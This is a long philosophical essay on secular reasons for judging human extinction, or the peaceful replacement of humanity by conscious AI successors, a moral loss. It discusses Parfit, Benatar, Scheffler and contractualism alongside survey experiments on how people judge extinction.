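# Secular reasons for thinking human extinction or replacement by AI a moral loss

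## What is being asked: extinction, replacement and secular grounds

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity. A young branch of philosophy, which some of its practitioners call existential ethics, studies whether it would be bad and why. For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought human extinction was possible. According to the doctrine of the great chain of being, a perfect God's creation could not lose any of its links, and Christians expected the world to end in eternal life for believers. In the nineteenth century, Georges Cuvier and other naturalists established that species do die out, and Christian belief declined among the educated. After that, people could ask what would be lost if humanity died out too.

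Humanity might end and leave nothing behind, or artificial minds might take its place. Many people find either prospect repugnant, even when they imagine that nobody suffers or is killed. This reaction is fairly easy to justify if God made human beings for a purpose, but without that premise it needs some other justification.

### Dying out and being extinct

Two people might agree that it would be bad if a pandemic ended humanity, but for different reasons. One is thinking of the roughly eight billion people who would die early, many of them in agony. The other agrees that those deaths would be bad but thinks the worst part is that nobody would ever exist again. The first is judging the process of dying out, while the second is mainly concerned with the lasting absence that follows it. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death but be untroubled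 by the thought of no longer existing.

Hardly anyone disputes that a violent extinction would be terrible. It would involve ordinary evils such as pain, early death, coercion and the despair of people who know they are the last. Even most of those who would like humanity to disappear condemn any method that involves killing. People disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would itself be bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that even if humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will die anyway, many horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will outlive them, and we need to explain why that should matter so much.

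We can separate the badness of humanity's absence from the badness of the process of extinction by imagining a process that harms no one. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) describes an extinction in which no new people come into existence and the final generation live out their lives, so that humanity ends in, say, 2200. Nobody dies prematurely. If the last people are content with this end, anything bad about it must lie in what comes after.

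Whether human extinction would be a loss also depends on what it is compared with. Mogensen compares two histories of the world that share the same past and differ in whether humans go extinct by some future date. The result depends on the future that extinction would prevent, rather than on whether human history as a whole has been worthwhile. Fanciullo thinks extinction is clearly better than an endless succession of generations whose lives are all miserable with no chance of improvement, and few defenders of humanity would disagree. The claim that extinction would be a loss is therefore about a future in which people's lives are generally worth living.

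### Three families of view

The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of thought about human extinction, sorts opinions on the subject into three families. Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people. They disagree about whether things get worse, get better or stay the same once the last person has died.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. If nothing about that process is bad, for example because everyone freely decides to have no children, then extinction isn't bad either. A common argument for this relies on the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. A couple who decide against having a child have not harmed that child, because no such child exists. Likewise, once humanity is gone, nobody remains to suffer from its absence. Torres leans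 towards an equivalence view and denies that it makes people complacent, since the deaths of eight billion people would be reason enough to prevent a catastrophe.

According to further-loss views, held by Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among others, the moral loss rises sharply when the last person dies. The best-known argument for this relies on the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, so chronic pain lowers a novelist's welfare even if it improves her novels. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and lives of a hundred years, about 500 trillion people would still be to come, more than sixty thousand times the number alive today. If their lives were good, then on the total view their absence would be a far greater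 loss than the deaths of everyone now living.

Pro-extinction views hold that humanity's absence would be better than its continuation, though not necessarily good. Some proponents, such as the philosopher David Benatar, argue that existence harms those who are brought into it. Others, as Mogensen reports, point to the torment that humans inflict on animals. Benatar thinks extinction is permissible only if it comes about through people ceasing to have children, so he can still agree that a massacre would be appalling.

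To justify the repugnance people feel at a painless end to humanity, one has to defend some kind of further-loss view. If an equivalence view is correct, the feeling is either a mistake or a response to pain and death that the person has not fully excluded from the imagined case.

### Welfare, and whatever else there may be

Torres's scheme groups people by their verdict, so it puts together further-loss theorists who agree on little else. Fanciullo divides them by their reasons. On the "welfare aggregation view", the value of humanity's future is just the sum of the welfare in future lives. On "additional value" views, the future has some value beyond that sum. Kaczmarek and Beard, two of the philosophers he discusses, hold that past people made sacrifices for later generations which will prove worthwhile only if those generations exist. Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value,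 meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it brings about. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, illustrates this kind of value with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which one can want to last without wanting any more sphinxes.

Fanciullo concedes that the additional value views are more attractive at first sight, but argues that they are untenable. Fanciullo imagines a long future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then improves the lives one at a time until all are just barely worth living. Somewhere along this series, the future goes from being worse than extinction to being better. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens when good lives begin to outweigh bad ones. If, for simplicity, each of *g* good lives adds an amount *w* and each of *b* bad lives subtracts the same amount, total welfare is *w*(*g* − *b*), and the future is better than extinction exactly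 when *g* is greater than *b*.

If humanity has an additional value *V*, the sum becomes *V* + *w*(*g* − *b*), which can be positive even when *b* is greater than *g*. Humanity's existence would then make up for a future in which bad lives outnumber good ones, which Fanciullo finds implausible. A defender could reply that the additional value counts only when the balance of welfare is already positive, but Fanciullo thinks this restriction would be arbitrary.

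The argument does show that a believer in additional value must explain how it trades off against welfare. It is less clear that the implication is absurd. People who value things besides welfare, such as a cathedral or a language, already accept that keeping them may make somebody worse off, and when *V* is small, the surplus of bad lives it can offset is small too. The objection is also weaker against someone who does not think of humanity's value as a quantity to be added to welfare.

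### Replacement

The word "extinction" can refer to more than one event. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, separates terminal extinction, in which the human species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successor. Torres adds normative extinction, in which there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. One can use these distinctions without accepting the article's polemical charge that a group of influential people in technology fear only final and normative extinction, and would be glad to see the species go if the right successors followed.

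Extinction in the strict sense is what Torres calls final extinction, in which humanity ends and nothing takes its place. In replacement, humanity ends but minds of another kind, here artificial ones, take its place. A successor is the being or population that replaces humanity. Replacement need not be violent. Torres imagines computer scientists creating a population of intelligent machines, after which humans dwindle until none are left. Some writers define "humanity" broadly enough to include these machines, and would say that humanity had survived. Using the word only for human beings avoids obscuring the disagreement about whether anything has been lost.

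The question is interesting only if the successors are good ones. A machine that killed everyone and then made nothing but paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI risk, would be a successor, but almost nobody would call the change an improvement. Finneron-Burns describes a harder case, in which the machines are conscious and cultured, feel emotions and continue to make scientific discoveries. They may live longer than humans, without disease or physical pain, and have more time for leisure. The thought experiment assumes that someone has built such minds, though whether anyone could is an empirical question.

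For any ground for calling humanity's end a loss, we can ask whether it would apply if nothing came after us, and whether it would apply if better minds did. The answers can differ. Suppose a woman regrets extinction solely because the universe would then contain no joy. If we were replaced by machines that felt more joy than humans ever did, she would have no reason for regret, because the world would have improved by her own standard.

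Finneron-Burns argues that anyone who objects to extinction because it would prevent worthwhile lives must explain what, if anything, would be wrong with machines replacing humans. Anyone who answers that what matters is intelligence and culture in human beings must then explain why human bodies matter apart from what humans can do with them. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests appealing to the kinship that humans feel with their own kind. This is a form of partiality, which means giving extra weight to someone or something because of one's own relation to it, as when a man leaves his savings to his sister although strangers need the money more. She concludes that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction, but kinship does not seem able to support so strong a claim. It could explain why humans would prefer a human future to a machine one, but it does not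 obviously show that a flourishing machine civilisation is no improvement on an empty planet.

### Bad, wrong and fitting to regret

Partiality makes it harder to say what sort of loss is in question. Mogensen considers only agent-neutral value, which reflects no particular individual's perspective. From that standpoint, the man's sister counts for no more than a stranger, and humans count for no more than machines whose lives go equally well. If humanity's end is a loss only from a human perspective, an agent-neutral comparison will not include it.

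An event can be bad, an act can be wrong, and a loss can merit regret, and these are three separate judgements. An earthquake is bad even though nobody has done wrong. Forging a will is wrong even if the forger directs the money to a hospital and more good comes of it. A family that leaves an old house for a better one may regret losing the old house without thinking the move bad or wrong. Their regret is fitting if the house merited it, whether or not such regret is common or does them any good.

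A person can also make one of these judgements about the end of humanity without making the others. They may think it would be very bad if everyone chose to remain childless, and still deny that anyone would be acting wrongly or that anybody may force them to have children. Conversely, Benatar can think humanity's absence better than its continuation, and still think it wrong to bring that absence about by killing. For replacement, the distinction between badness and regret matters most. Someone might accept that the machines have made the world better and that nobody was wronged, and still grieve for humanity. A ground that makes sense of this grief justifies part of the original reaction, even if it gives no reason to think the outcome worse or that anyone has a duty to prevent it.

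### What makes a ground secular

A ground is secular if it does not depend on God, revelation or a divine purpose. It need not deny any of these, and a believer and an atheist can both hold that a universe without joy is worse than one with it. The claim that human beings bear God's image is not a secular ground, because it presupposes God.

The sanctity of life is the claim that human life deserves respect in itself, whatever it is worth to the person living it. This idea has a long religious history, but it is still a secular ground if someone can state and defend it without appealing to God. A secular ground can also rest on a bold claim about reality. For example, a philosopher can hold, with Plato, that goodness exists independently of what anyone thinks or feels, without making any claim about God.

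### One source of badness at a time

Actual catastrophes are bad in many ways at once. A nuclear war that killed everyone would bring pain, early death, the end of every attachment, the ruin of art and science, and an empty future. Horror at such a war is therefore poor evidence about which of these matter in themselves, so philosophers invent cases that remove every source of badness but one. If humanity's end still seems bad without the pain, early deaths and coercion, the reason must lie in the absence that follows. If machines then live lives at least as good as those humans would have lived, missing welfare can no longer be the explanation. Anything that still seems lost must be of another kind, perhaps humanity's final value or human beings' relation to humanity.

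The procedure is not foolproof. A consideration that seems weak alone may matter more when combined with others, so a ground that fails when tested by itself may still count in other cases. People also do not always imagine the case as described. Someone told that the last generation died old and content may still picture a disaster. Their revulsion would then be a response to the disaster, so it would not be evidence about whether the absence of humans is bad.

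## How people judge extinction in experiments, and whether repugnance is evidence

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would think of human extinction, but psychologists have only recently begun to check. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Participants who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51), which suggests that they cared at least partly about the future that extinction would prevent.

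People who say extinction would be bad may be thinking of the deaths or of the absence of people afterwards. To separate the two, Schubert and colleagues adapted a comparison from Derek Parfit for their main experiments. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Those who ranked them in this order then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted anyone who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

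The British sample had 1,251 people, split at random into five groups. The control group read the outcomes as above. The second group read a version in which the victims were zebras, and the third read one in which the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. The fourth group read the control version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% and go on to a long future. The last group read that this future would be extremely good, with no war, crime or depression, and that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

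Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 members of the American public. They also ran the control and very-good-future versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects) as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

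| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 36.9% (24 of 65) | 85.7% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) | – | – |
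| Very good future | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 76.8% (63 of 82) | 94.6% (35 of 37) |

### What the answers reveal

In both public samples, reminding people of the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and promising a very good future more than tripled it. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people ordinarily focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. The zebra and sterilisation results support this conclusion, because those versions involve no human deaths that could dominate the comparison. The American result for sterilisation is weaker, since the rise from 18.8% to 28.8% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

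The control group's answers do not show that three quarters of the British public hold an equivalence view. Suppose that killing each 1% of the world's population is bad to degree *d*, and that the lasting absence of humans adds a further badness *L*. The difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying is 80*d*, and the difference between 80% and 100% dying is 20*d* + *L*. The second difference is greater only if *L* is more than 60*d*. With eight billion people alive, participants would be counted as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they thought humanity's absence worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would have answered with the majority.

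The rise to 77% also doesn't show which reason moved people. The description of the very good future changed several things at once, so participants may have regretted the happiness that would never exist, the loss of all knowledge and culture, or the lost chance to end war. Caviola et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, provides some evidence for the first reason, since participants considered it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. But when Schubert and colleagues asked their 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

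### Later surveys, and the question they leave out

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked participants whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct within the next hundred years. In 2022, 68.6% of 185 Americans said "bad", as did 69.9% of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66.1% of 251 Americans in 2024. Between 6% and 10% of each sample said "good", and the rest, roughly a fifth to a quarter, said "neither". The shares saying "bad" are lower than the 78% from 2019, perhaps because the earlier question did not offer "neither". All three samples came from online panels, so the percentages are only a rough guide to national opinion.

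Coleman and colleagues also asked the Americans for their reasons. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, breach a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people dying. Only the last is about the process of dying out. Most participants pictured a catastrophe full of suffering, and they thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still tended to call extinction bad when it involved no suffering. This is the closest these surveys come to supporting a further-loss view, but it is not conclusive, because a painless extinction can still cut billions of lives short.

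None of these studies mentions a successor. Coleman and colleagues list advanced AI among the possible causes of extinction, alongside nuclear war and asteroids, but do not ask what participants would think if the AI then went on to live well. A search found no survey that asks the public whether replacement by AI would be a loss, though several ask related questions. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) introduced a nationally representative American survey on the subject. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* uses 2,401 responses from the survey's 2021 and 2023 waves to study what people expect of a world in which sentient AI is widespread. Its six forecasts concern matters such as the exploitation of AI labour, cruelty to AI and campaigns for AI rights, so they presuppose that humans still exist. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American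 adults, reported by GovTech, 47% thought AI bad for humanity and 31% did not. But 71% were worried about permanent job losses, so many of those who answered "bad" may not have had the replacement of humanity in mind.

Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley, whom AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites, guesses that roughly one in ten people who work on AI would not mind humanity's end, because they think AI would be morally better than we are and would improve the universe. He guesses that about 5% would accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

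A survey on replacement would have to persuade participants that the successors were as good as humans. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 519 people read about robots that could do everything humans can, then rated how much moral concern they felt for them. A replacement survey could describe the successors in a similar way, but it would also have to say that they were conscious, since a participant might believe that a robot could do everything a human does and feel nothing. Otherwise, people who objected to replacement might only be objecting to a world of unconscious machines.

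### Kass's defence of repugnance

The physician and bioethicist Leon Kass has argued that repugnance can deserve trust even when people cannot explain it. He was writing about human cloning, after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but his argument could also apply if most people recoiled from replacement by AI and could not say why. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998; first published in 1997) concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he holds that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words.

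Kass points to acts that nearly everyone abhors, such as incest between father and daughter even when both consent, mutilating corpses and eating human flesh. Few people could fully justify their horror at these acts, he argues, but nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Someone who said incest is wrong only because inbreeding carries genetic risks would seem to have missed the point. Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it, and that those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition bear the burden of proof.

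Kass is surely right that people can recognise things without being able to say how, as when a native speaker hears that a sentence is ungrammatical but cannot state the rule. Someone who recoils from replacement but has no theory to offer is therefore not necessarily confused. But unreliable reactions feel the same as reliable ones. Many people have felt sincere revulsion at interracial marriage, and they too could have appealed to a wisdom beyond words. Kass allows that some repugnances are mistaken, but the strength of the feeling does not help us tell which ones. Other critics, who call such reactions the "yuck factor", go further and object, as BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports, that public policy should rest on reason and not on evolved responses to dangers such as spiders.

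Kass's argument is harder to apply to humanity's end than to his own examples, because he describes a repugnance that people feel immediately and without argument. When Schubert and colleagues gave no prompt, most participants seem to have reacted first to the killing, and many more gave weight to the lost future once somebody had pointed it out. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The judgement that humanity's absence matters greatly therefore looks more like a product of reflection than of immediate disgust, although the experiments asked about badness and did not measure disgust. As for replacement by AI, Kass's argument puts the burden of proof on those who defend it only if the repugnance is widespread, and nobody seems to have found out whether it is.

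### Explanations that would discredit the reaction

A debunking explanation traces a judgement to a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Repugnance at humanity's end has at least four candidate explanations of this kind.

In-group bias is the most obvious explanation for repugnance at replacement by AI. People favour those who resemble them, and machines would be less like us than any group of humans. Those who call a preference for humans speciesism, by analogy with racism, think this bias explains the reaction completely. It explains attitudes to extinction with no successor less well, because there is no rival group to disfavour. In the experiments, sympathy with fellow humans seems to have drawn attention to the victims and away from the loss of the species. Participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras rather than humans.

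People are also attached to the status quo, and may dislike replacement simply because it is a change. One test is to ask about the reverse case, in which conscious machines have always lived on a planet and someone proposes letting them dwindle while somewhat happier humans take over. People who find this equally repugnant may be favouring whatever already exists, since a preference for humans alone would not explain their reaction. In-group bias is a better explanation if they welcome the proposal. It is disputable, though, whether attachment to existing things is a bias or a reasonable response to their value.

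Evolution may explain why people find extinction repugnant, since creatures who wanted and cared for offspring left more descendants than those who did not. The wish for descendants would therefore be common even if the end of a family line were not bad, and human extinction would frustrate that wish completely. The forum post *why i am not a successionist* accepts roughly this account. It opposes replacement because of a preference for one's own kind, which it describes as "hardwired" by biology and compares to preferring one's own family over smarter and kinder strangers. But a wish for descendants does not easily explain why a childless person would mind the end of other people's families. Evolution also gave us our aversion to pain, and few conclude that pain is not bad. Anyone who dismisses the attachment to humanity because it evolved must explain why the concern for happiness, on which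 the case for happier successors depends, should not be dismissed for the same reason.

Finally, the reaction might be a habit left over from religion. If a culture teaches for centuries that God made human beings for a purpose, its members may still feel that humans are irreplaceable after they stop believing the doctrine. The repugnance atheists feel would then not be evidence of a secular reason for it. If the habit came specifically from Christianity, one might expect extinction to trouble people less in China than in the United States, but Coleman and colleagues found that almost the same share called it bad in both countries. This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because the Chinese sample was small, other traditions may teach something similar, and the question was not about replacement.

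### Why debunking does not settle the matter

Suppose a man believes that his new neighbour is a thief, solely because he is prejudiced against foreigners. Once we know this, his belief gives us no reason to think the neighbour either dishonest or honest. To find out, we would need other evidence, such as stolen goods. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for inferring that a belief is false because it has a disreputable origin.

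We can put the same point in terms of probability. Let *R* be the fact that people feel repugnance at humanity's end, and *L* the claim that its end would be a loss. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of *L* after learning *R* are the prior odds multiplied by *P*(*R* | *L*) / *P*(*R* | not *L*), which is how many times more likely the reaction is if *L* is true than if it is false. A complete debunking explanation makes the reaction equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who began at even odds should stay there, and someone who believed *L* only because of the reaction should now suspend judgement.

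Few debunking explanations are complete. To establish that a reaction is no evidence at all, a critic has to show that the suspected cause is at work, that it accounts for the whole reaction, and that it has no connection with the truth of the judgement. The last requirement is particularly hard to meet when the judgement is about partiality. A mother's devotion to her child has an evolutionary explanation, but most people think that her relationship to the child gives her a real reason to put the child first. If there are similar reasons to favour humanity, tracing the feeling to kinship does not discredit it. Kinship may be the reason itself, though such a reason would carry no weight with an impartial observer.

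Those who defend the reaction also need to say what would be lost, without just repeating that the prospect is repugnant, and their account should hold in cases where the suspected bias could not apply. The zebra experiment is a modest example. The British participants had no wish for zebra descendants and no loyalty to zebras as their own kind, yet 44% judged going from losing most zebras to losing all of them worse than going from losing none to losing most. They may have cared about the species itself, or they may have given each animal's death so little weight that the loss of the species outweighed it. No participant read that a better animal would replace the zebras, so the result does not show how people judge replacement.

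## The last generation: a painless end that everyone accepts

In one scenario, everyone alive today freely decides to have no children. Machines take over the heavy work as the population ages, and the last people die comfortably of old age. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) describes a version in which people gain from the decision. They discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies.

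The end might also come without anyone choosing it, if a mild virus left everyone infertile. Nobody would then have acted wrongly, though the outcome might still be bad. It is harder to imagine everyone being content in this version, because many people would have wanted children.

Since nobody dies early or in pain, any loss must be of another kind. The loss might be the welfare that later people would have had, or it might fall on the last people themselves, if they care about things that depend on later generations.

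### The happiness that never happens

Sidgwick writes in *Methods of Ethics* that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for a utilitarian, if human happiness is superior to that of other animals, as people commonly believe. But he denies that a single celibate does anything wrong. Just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army might break, one person can stay childless while others are having plenty of children. This excuse depends on the belief that few people will do the same, so a generation that refuses together can't use it.

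Parfit (1984) asks us to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people (80% in a later version by Schubert and colleagues) and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believes most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's possible history were a single day, less than a second would have passed.

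Parfit says that Sidgwick would agree, and credits him with the claim that the destruction of mankind would be the greatest crime, but Sidgwick's sentence is about refusing to have children. On the total view, destroying mankind and refusing to have children are morally closer than they seem, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a generation consists of 8 billion people, a full life is worth 50 units of welfare to the person living it, and humanity would otherwise last for ten more generations. Anyone killed in a war loses half of that welfare. After a war that kills 99% of people, the survivors take so long to repopulate the world that two generations' worth of people never exist. A last generation with no children to raise might live slightly better than we do, at 60 units each. The table gives total welfare in billions of units.

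| Outcome | Present generation | Later generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 400 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| War that kills 99% | 202 | 3,200 | 3,402 |
| War that kills 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Contented, childless last generation | 480 | 0 | 480 |

The war that kills 99% reduces total welfare by 998 billion units compared with peace, and the war that kills everyone reduces it by another 3,202 billion. The calculation therefore supports Parfit even if humanity would have lasted only ten more generations. On the same calculation, the contented end is far worse than the war that kills 99%, which many people would find absurd. A defender of the total view can reply that starting the war might be a worse act, because it involves mass murder, even though its outcome is less bad. But anyone who thinks the war's outcome is also worse must believe that something matters besides the sum of welfare.

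All this assumes that the later lives would be good. The total view also has a well-known problem, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that 401 billion people whose lives are worth only one unit each would be better than 8 billion people at 50 units each, because the total would be 401 billion units rather than 400 billion. Anyone who relies on the total view to condemn the last generation's choice has to accept this conclusion or find a principle that avoids it.

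### Achievements still to come

Parfit mentions a second group who would share his verdict on the two wars but care little about the sum of happiness. They care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They expect the highest achievements to lie in the future, so they would consider a childless end a great loss even if everyone enjoyed it.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, doubts that this supports a long history for its own sake, since discovering a given number of chemical elements over many centuries is no better than discovering them quickly. He finds it more plausible that humanity's highest point has some special value, and a longer history gives us more chances to reach a higher one. But once we had reached a peak we could not surpass, this reason to continue would disappear, and might even become a reason to stop. Handfield cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka's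 remark that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last two fights, in which he boxed far below his best. A last generation that came after humanity's best work would therefore have less to regret than one that stopped while science was still advancing.

### An end that is worse for nobody

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Jan Narveson argued that utilitarians want people to be happy but need not want more happy people. On this person-affecting view, a couple have no duty to create a happy child, but they do have a reason not to create a miserable one, because that child would suffer. The view also gives no reason to regret the 4,000 billion units of happiness that the last generation forgoes, because nobody is deprived of them.

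Parfit rejects this view because of cases like Clare's. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills it at forty, though its life will probably be well worth living. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think it would be worse if Clare did not wait, even though this would be worse for nobody, since the first child would otherwise never have existed. So an outcome can apparently be worse without being worse for anyone.

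The example does not settle what to think about the last generation. Clare will have a child whatever she decides, and her choice affects only which child it is, whereas the last generation is choosing whether to have children at all. Someone can consistently think it better that any future people have good lives, and still be indifferent to whether there are any. Parfit acknowledges that choices affecting how many people exist raise the hardest questions. He came to favour a wider principle, on which being brought into existence can benefit a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. If that is right, the last generation withholds enormous benefits, although the people who would have received them will never exist.

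Even if the outcome is worse, the choice may not be wrong. Parfit suggests that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for no one and have no other moral flaw. In his thousand-year case, the alternative would be worse for people who had children, because they would give up more than nine hundred years of life. An ordinary generation would give up less, but pregnancy and child-rearing are heavy burdens for people who do not want them. The principle therefore does not imply that either generation acts wrongly by having no children.

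### What the last people owe the unborn

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The grounds for rejection must be personal, meaning they concern what the principle would impose on some individual. She considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from coming into existence, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma.

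Finneron-Burns argues that under contractualism, extinction can be wrong only because of its effects on people who exist, such as pain or trauma. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle. The end of civilisation may be regrettable, but it is not in itself a burden on any individual, so it counts only through its effects on people. If the last generation chooses freely and dies content, it suffers neither pain nor trauma, and contractualism gives no grounds for objecting. Deliberately releasing a virus that made everyone infertile would be different, because many people would have strong personal grounds for objecting. But contractualism is a theory of wrongness, so the argument doesn't settle whether the contented end would be bad.

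Finneron-Burns assumes that non-existence cannot harm merely possible people and that they therefore have no claim to exist. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that nothing in contractualism itself requires this, so possible people might have "existential" claims. Their reply would make the last generation's choice easier to condemn, but it would also affect ordinary family planning. A couple who stopped at two children would need to show that the burden of raising a third outweighed that possible child's claim to exist. Perhaps it usually would, but many people will think that the couple do not owe a possible child any such justification.

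### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar thinks the last generation would be doing something good. He is an antinatalist, which *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) defines as someone who assigns a negative value to reproduction. His main argument compares the outcome if a person exists with the outcome if that person never does.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
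|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good that there is none |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that there is none |

Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing is therefore better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure. He accepts that even a blissful life with a single pinprick would be worse than no life at all. He concludes, in words that Mogensen quotes, that it would be "better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

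Benatar claims that the asymmetry explains some ordinary judgements. We are sad to think of people suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one. We also think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.

The main reply is that Benatar judges pain and pleasure by different standards, and that either standard would treat them alike if he applied it to both. If the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, he is judging impersonally, and the absence of pleasure should then be bad, or at least worse than its presence. If an absence matters only when it matters to somebody who exists, the absence of pleasure is not bad, but the absence of pain is not good either.

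Benatar answers with an analogy about two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and lacks the capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Benatar suggests that pleasure is likewise good for those who exist, but that those who never exist are no worse off for lacking it. The analogy is doubtful because a capacity for quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure is good in itself and not just as a remedy for pain.

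The ordinary judgements don't require Benatar's table either. There may be no duty to create happy people because duties not to harm are stricter than duties to benefit, and because having a child is so demanding for the parents. A person can also prefer a world with more happiness without grieving for anyone in particular. If the reply succeeds, the last generation's choice is better only if enough of the lives it prevents would have been bad.

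### What the last people are attached to

The last people might have something to regret even if they owe nothing to the unborn. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler thinks most people would still be deeply dismayed, and many would lose their reasons for doing what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in starting on a treatment that was decades away. People who design safer buildings, reform institutions or add to a tradition of scholarship would face the same difficulty.

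The asteroid kills people, so the dismay might be for the victims. Scheffler turns to a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early as a result. Scheffler still expects widespread apathy and despair, and he thinks that even activities with no distant goal, such as enjoying art or good food, might seem less worthwhile.

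He concludes from this that we are less selfish than we might suppose. We manage to live with the knowledge that everyone now alive will die, including everyone we love, but the prospect that nobody will replace them would upset us far more. In this respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler's prediction of how people would react may be too bleak. Harry Frankfurt, in a reply in the same book, points out that the value of music and friendship does not depend on later generations. Relieving somebody's pain would be just as worthwhile on the last day of human history. But Scheffler does not need every activity to lose its value. If people lost confidence in a large share of what they now do, the last generation would be less contented than the original case assumes.

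It also matters whether the last people are worse off because they know that no one will follow them, or simply because no one will. Suppose they wrongly believe a distant colony is thriving. They feel no despair, but their long-term projects still fail. The Success Theory, a theory of welfare that Parfit discusses, implies that this can make their lives go worse. In Parfit's example, an exiled father tried to prepare his children well for life, but their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, and he never finds out. On the Success Theory, this is bad for him, even if it happens after his death, because one of the things he most wanted was to be a successful parent. On the same theory, it would not be bad for him if an avalanche killed one of his children, because that would not be a failure in his own life.

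On this theory, the cancer researcher loses something if extinction means that nobody lives to receive the treatment. Someone who merely hopes that humanity will go on does not have a worse life if that hope fails. The theory is contestable, since those who think that welfare consists only of experiences will say that the deceived last generation loses nothing.

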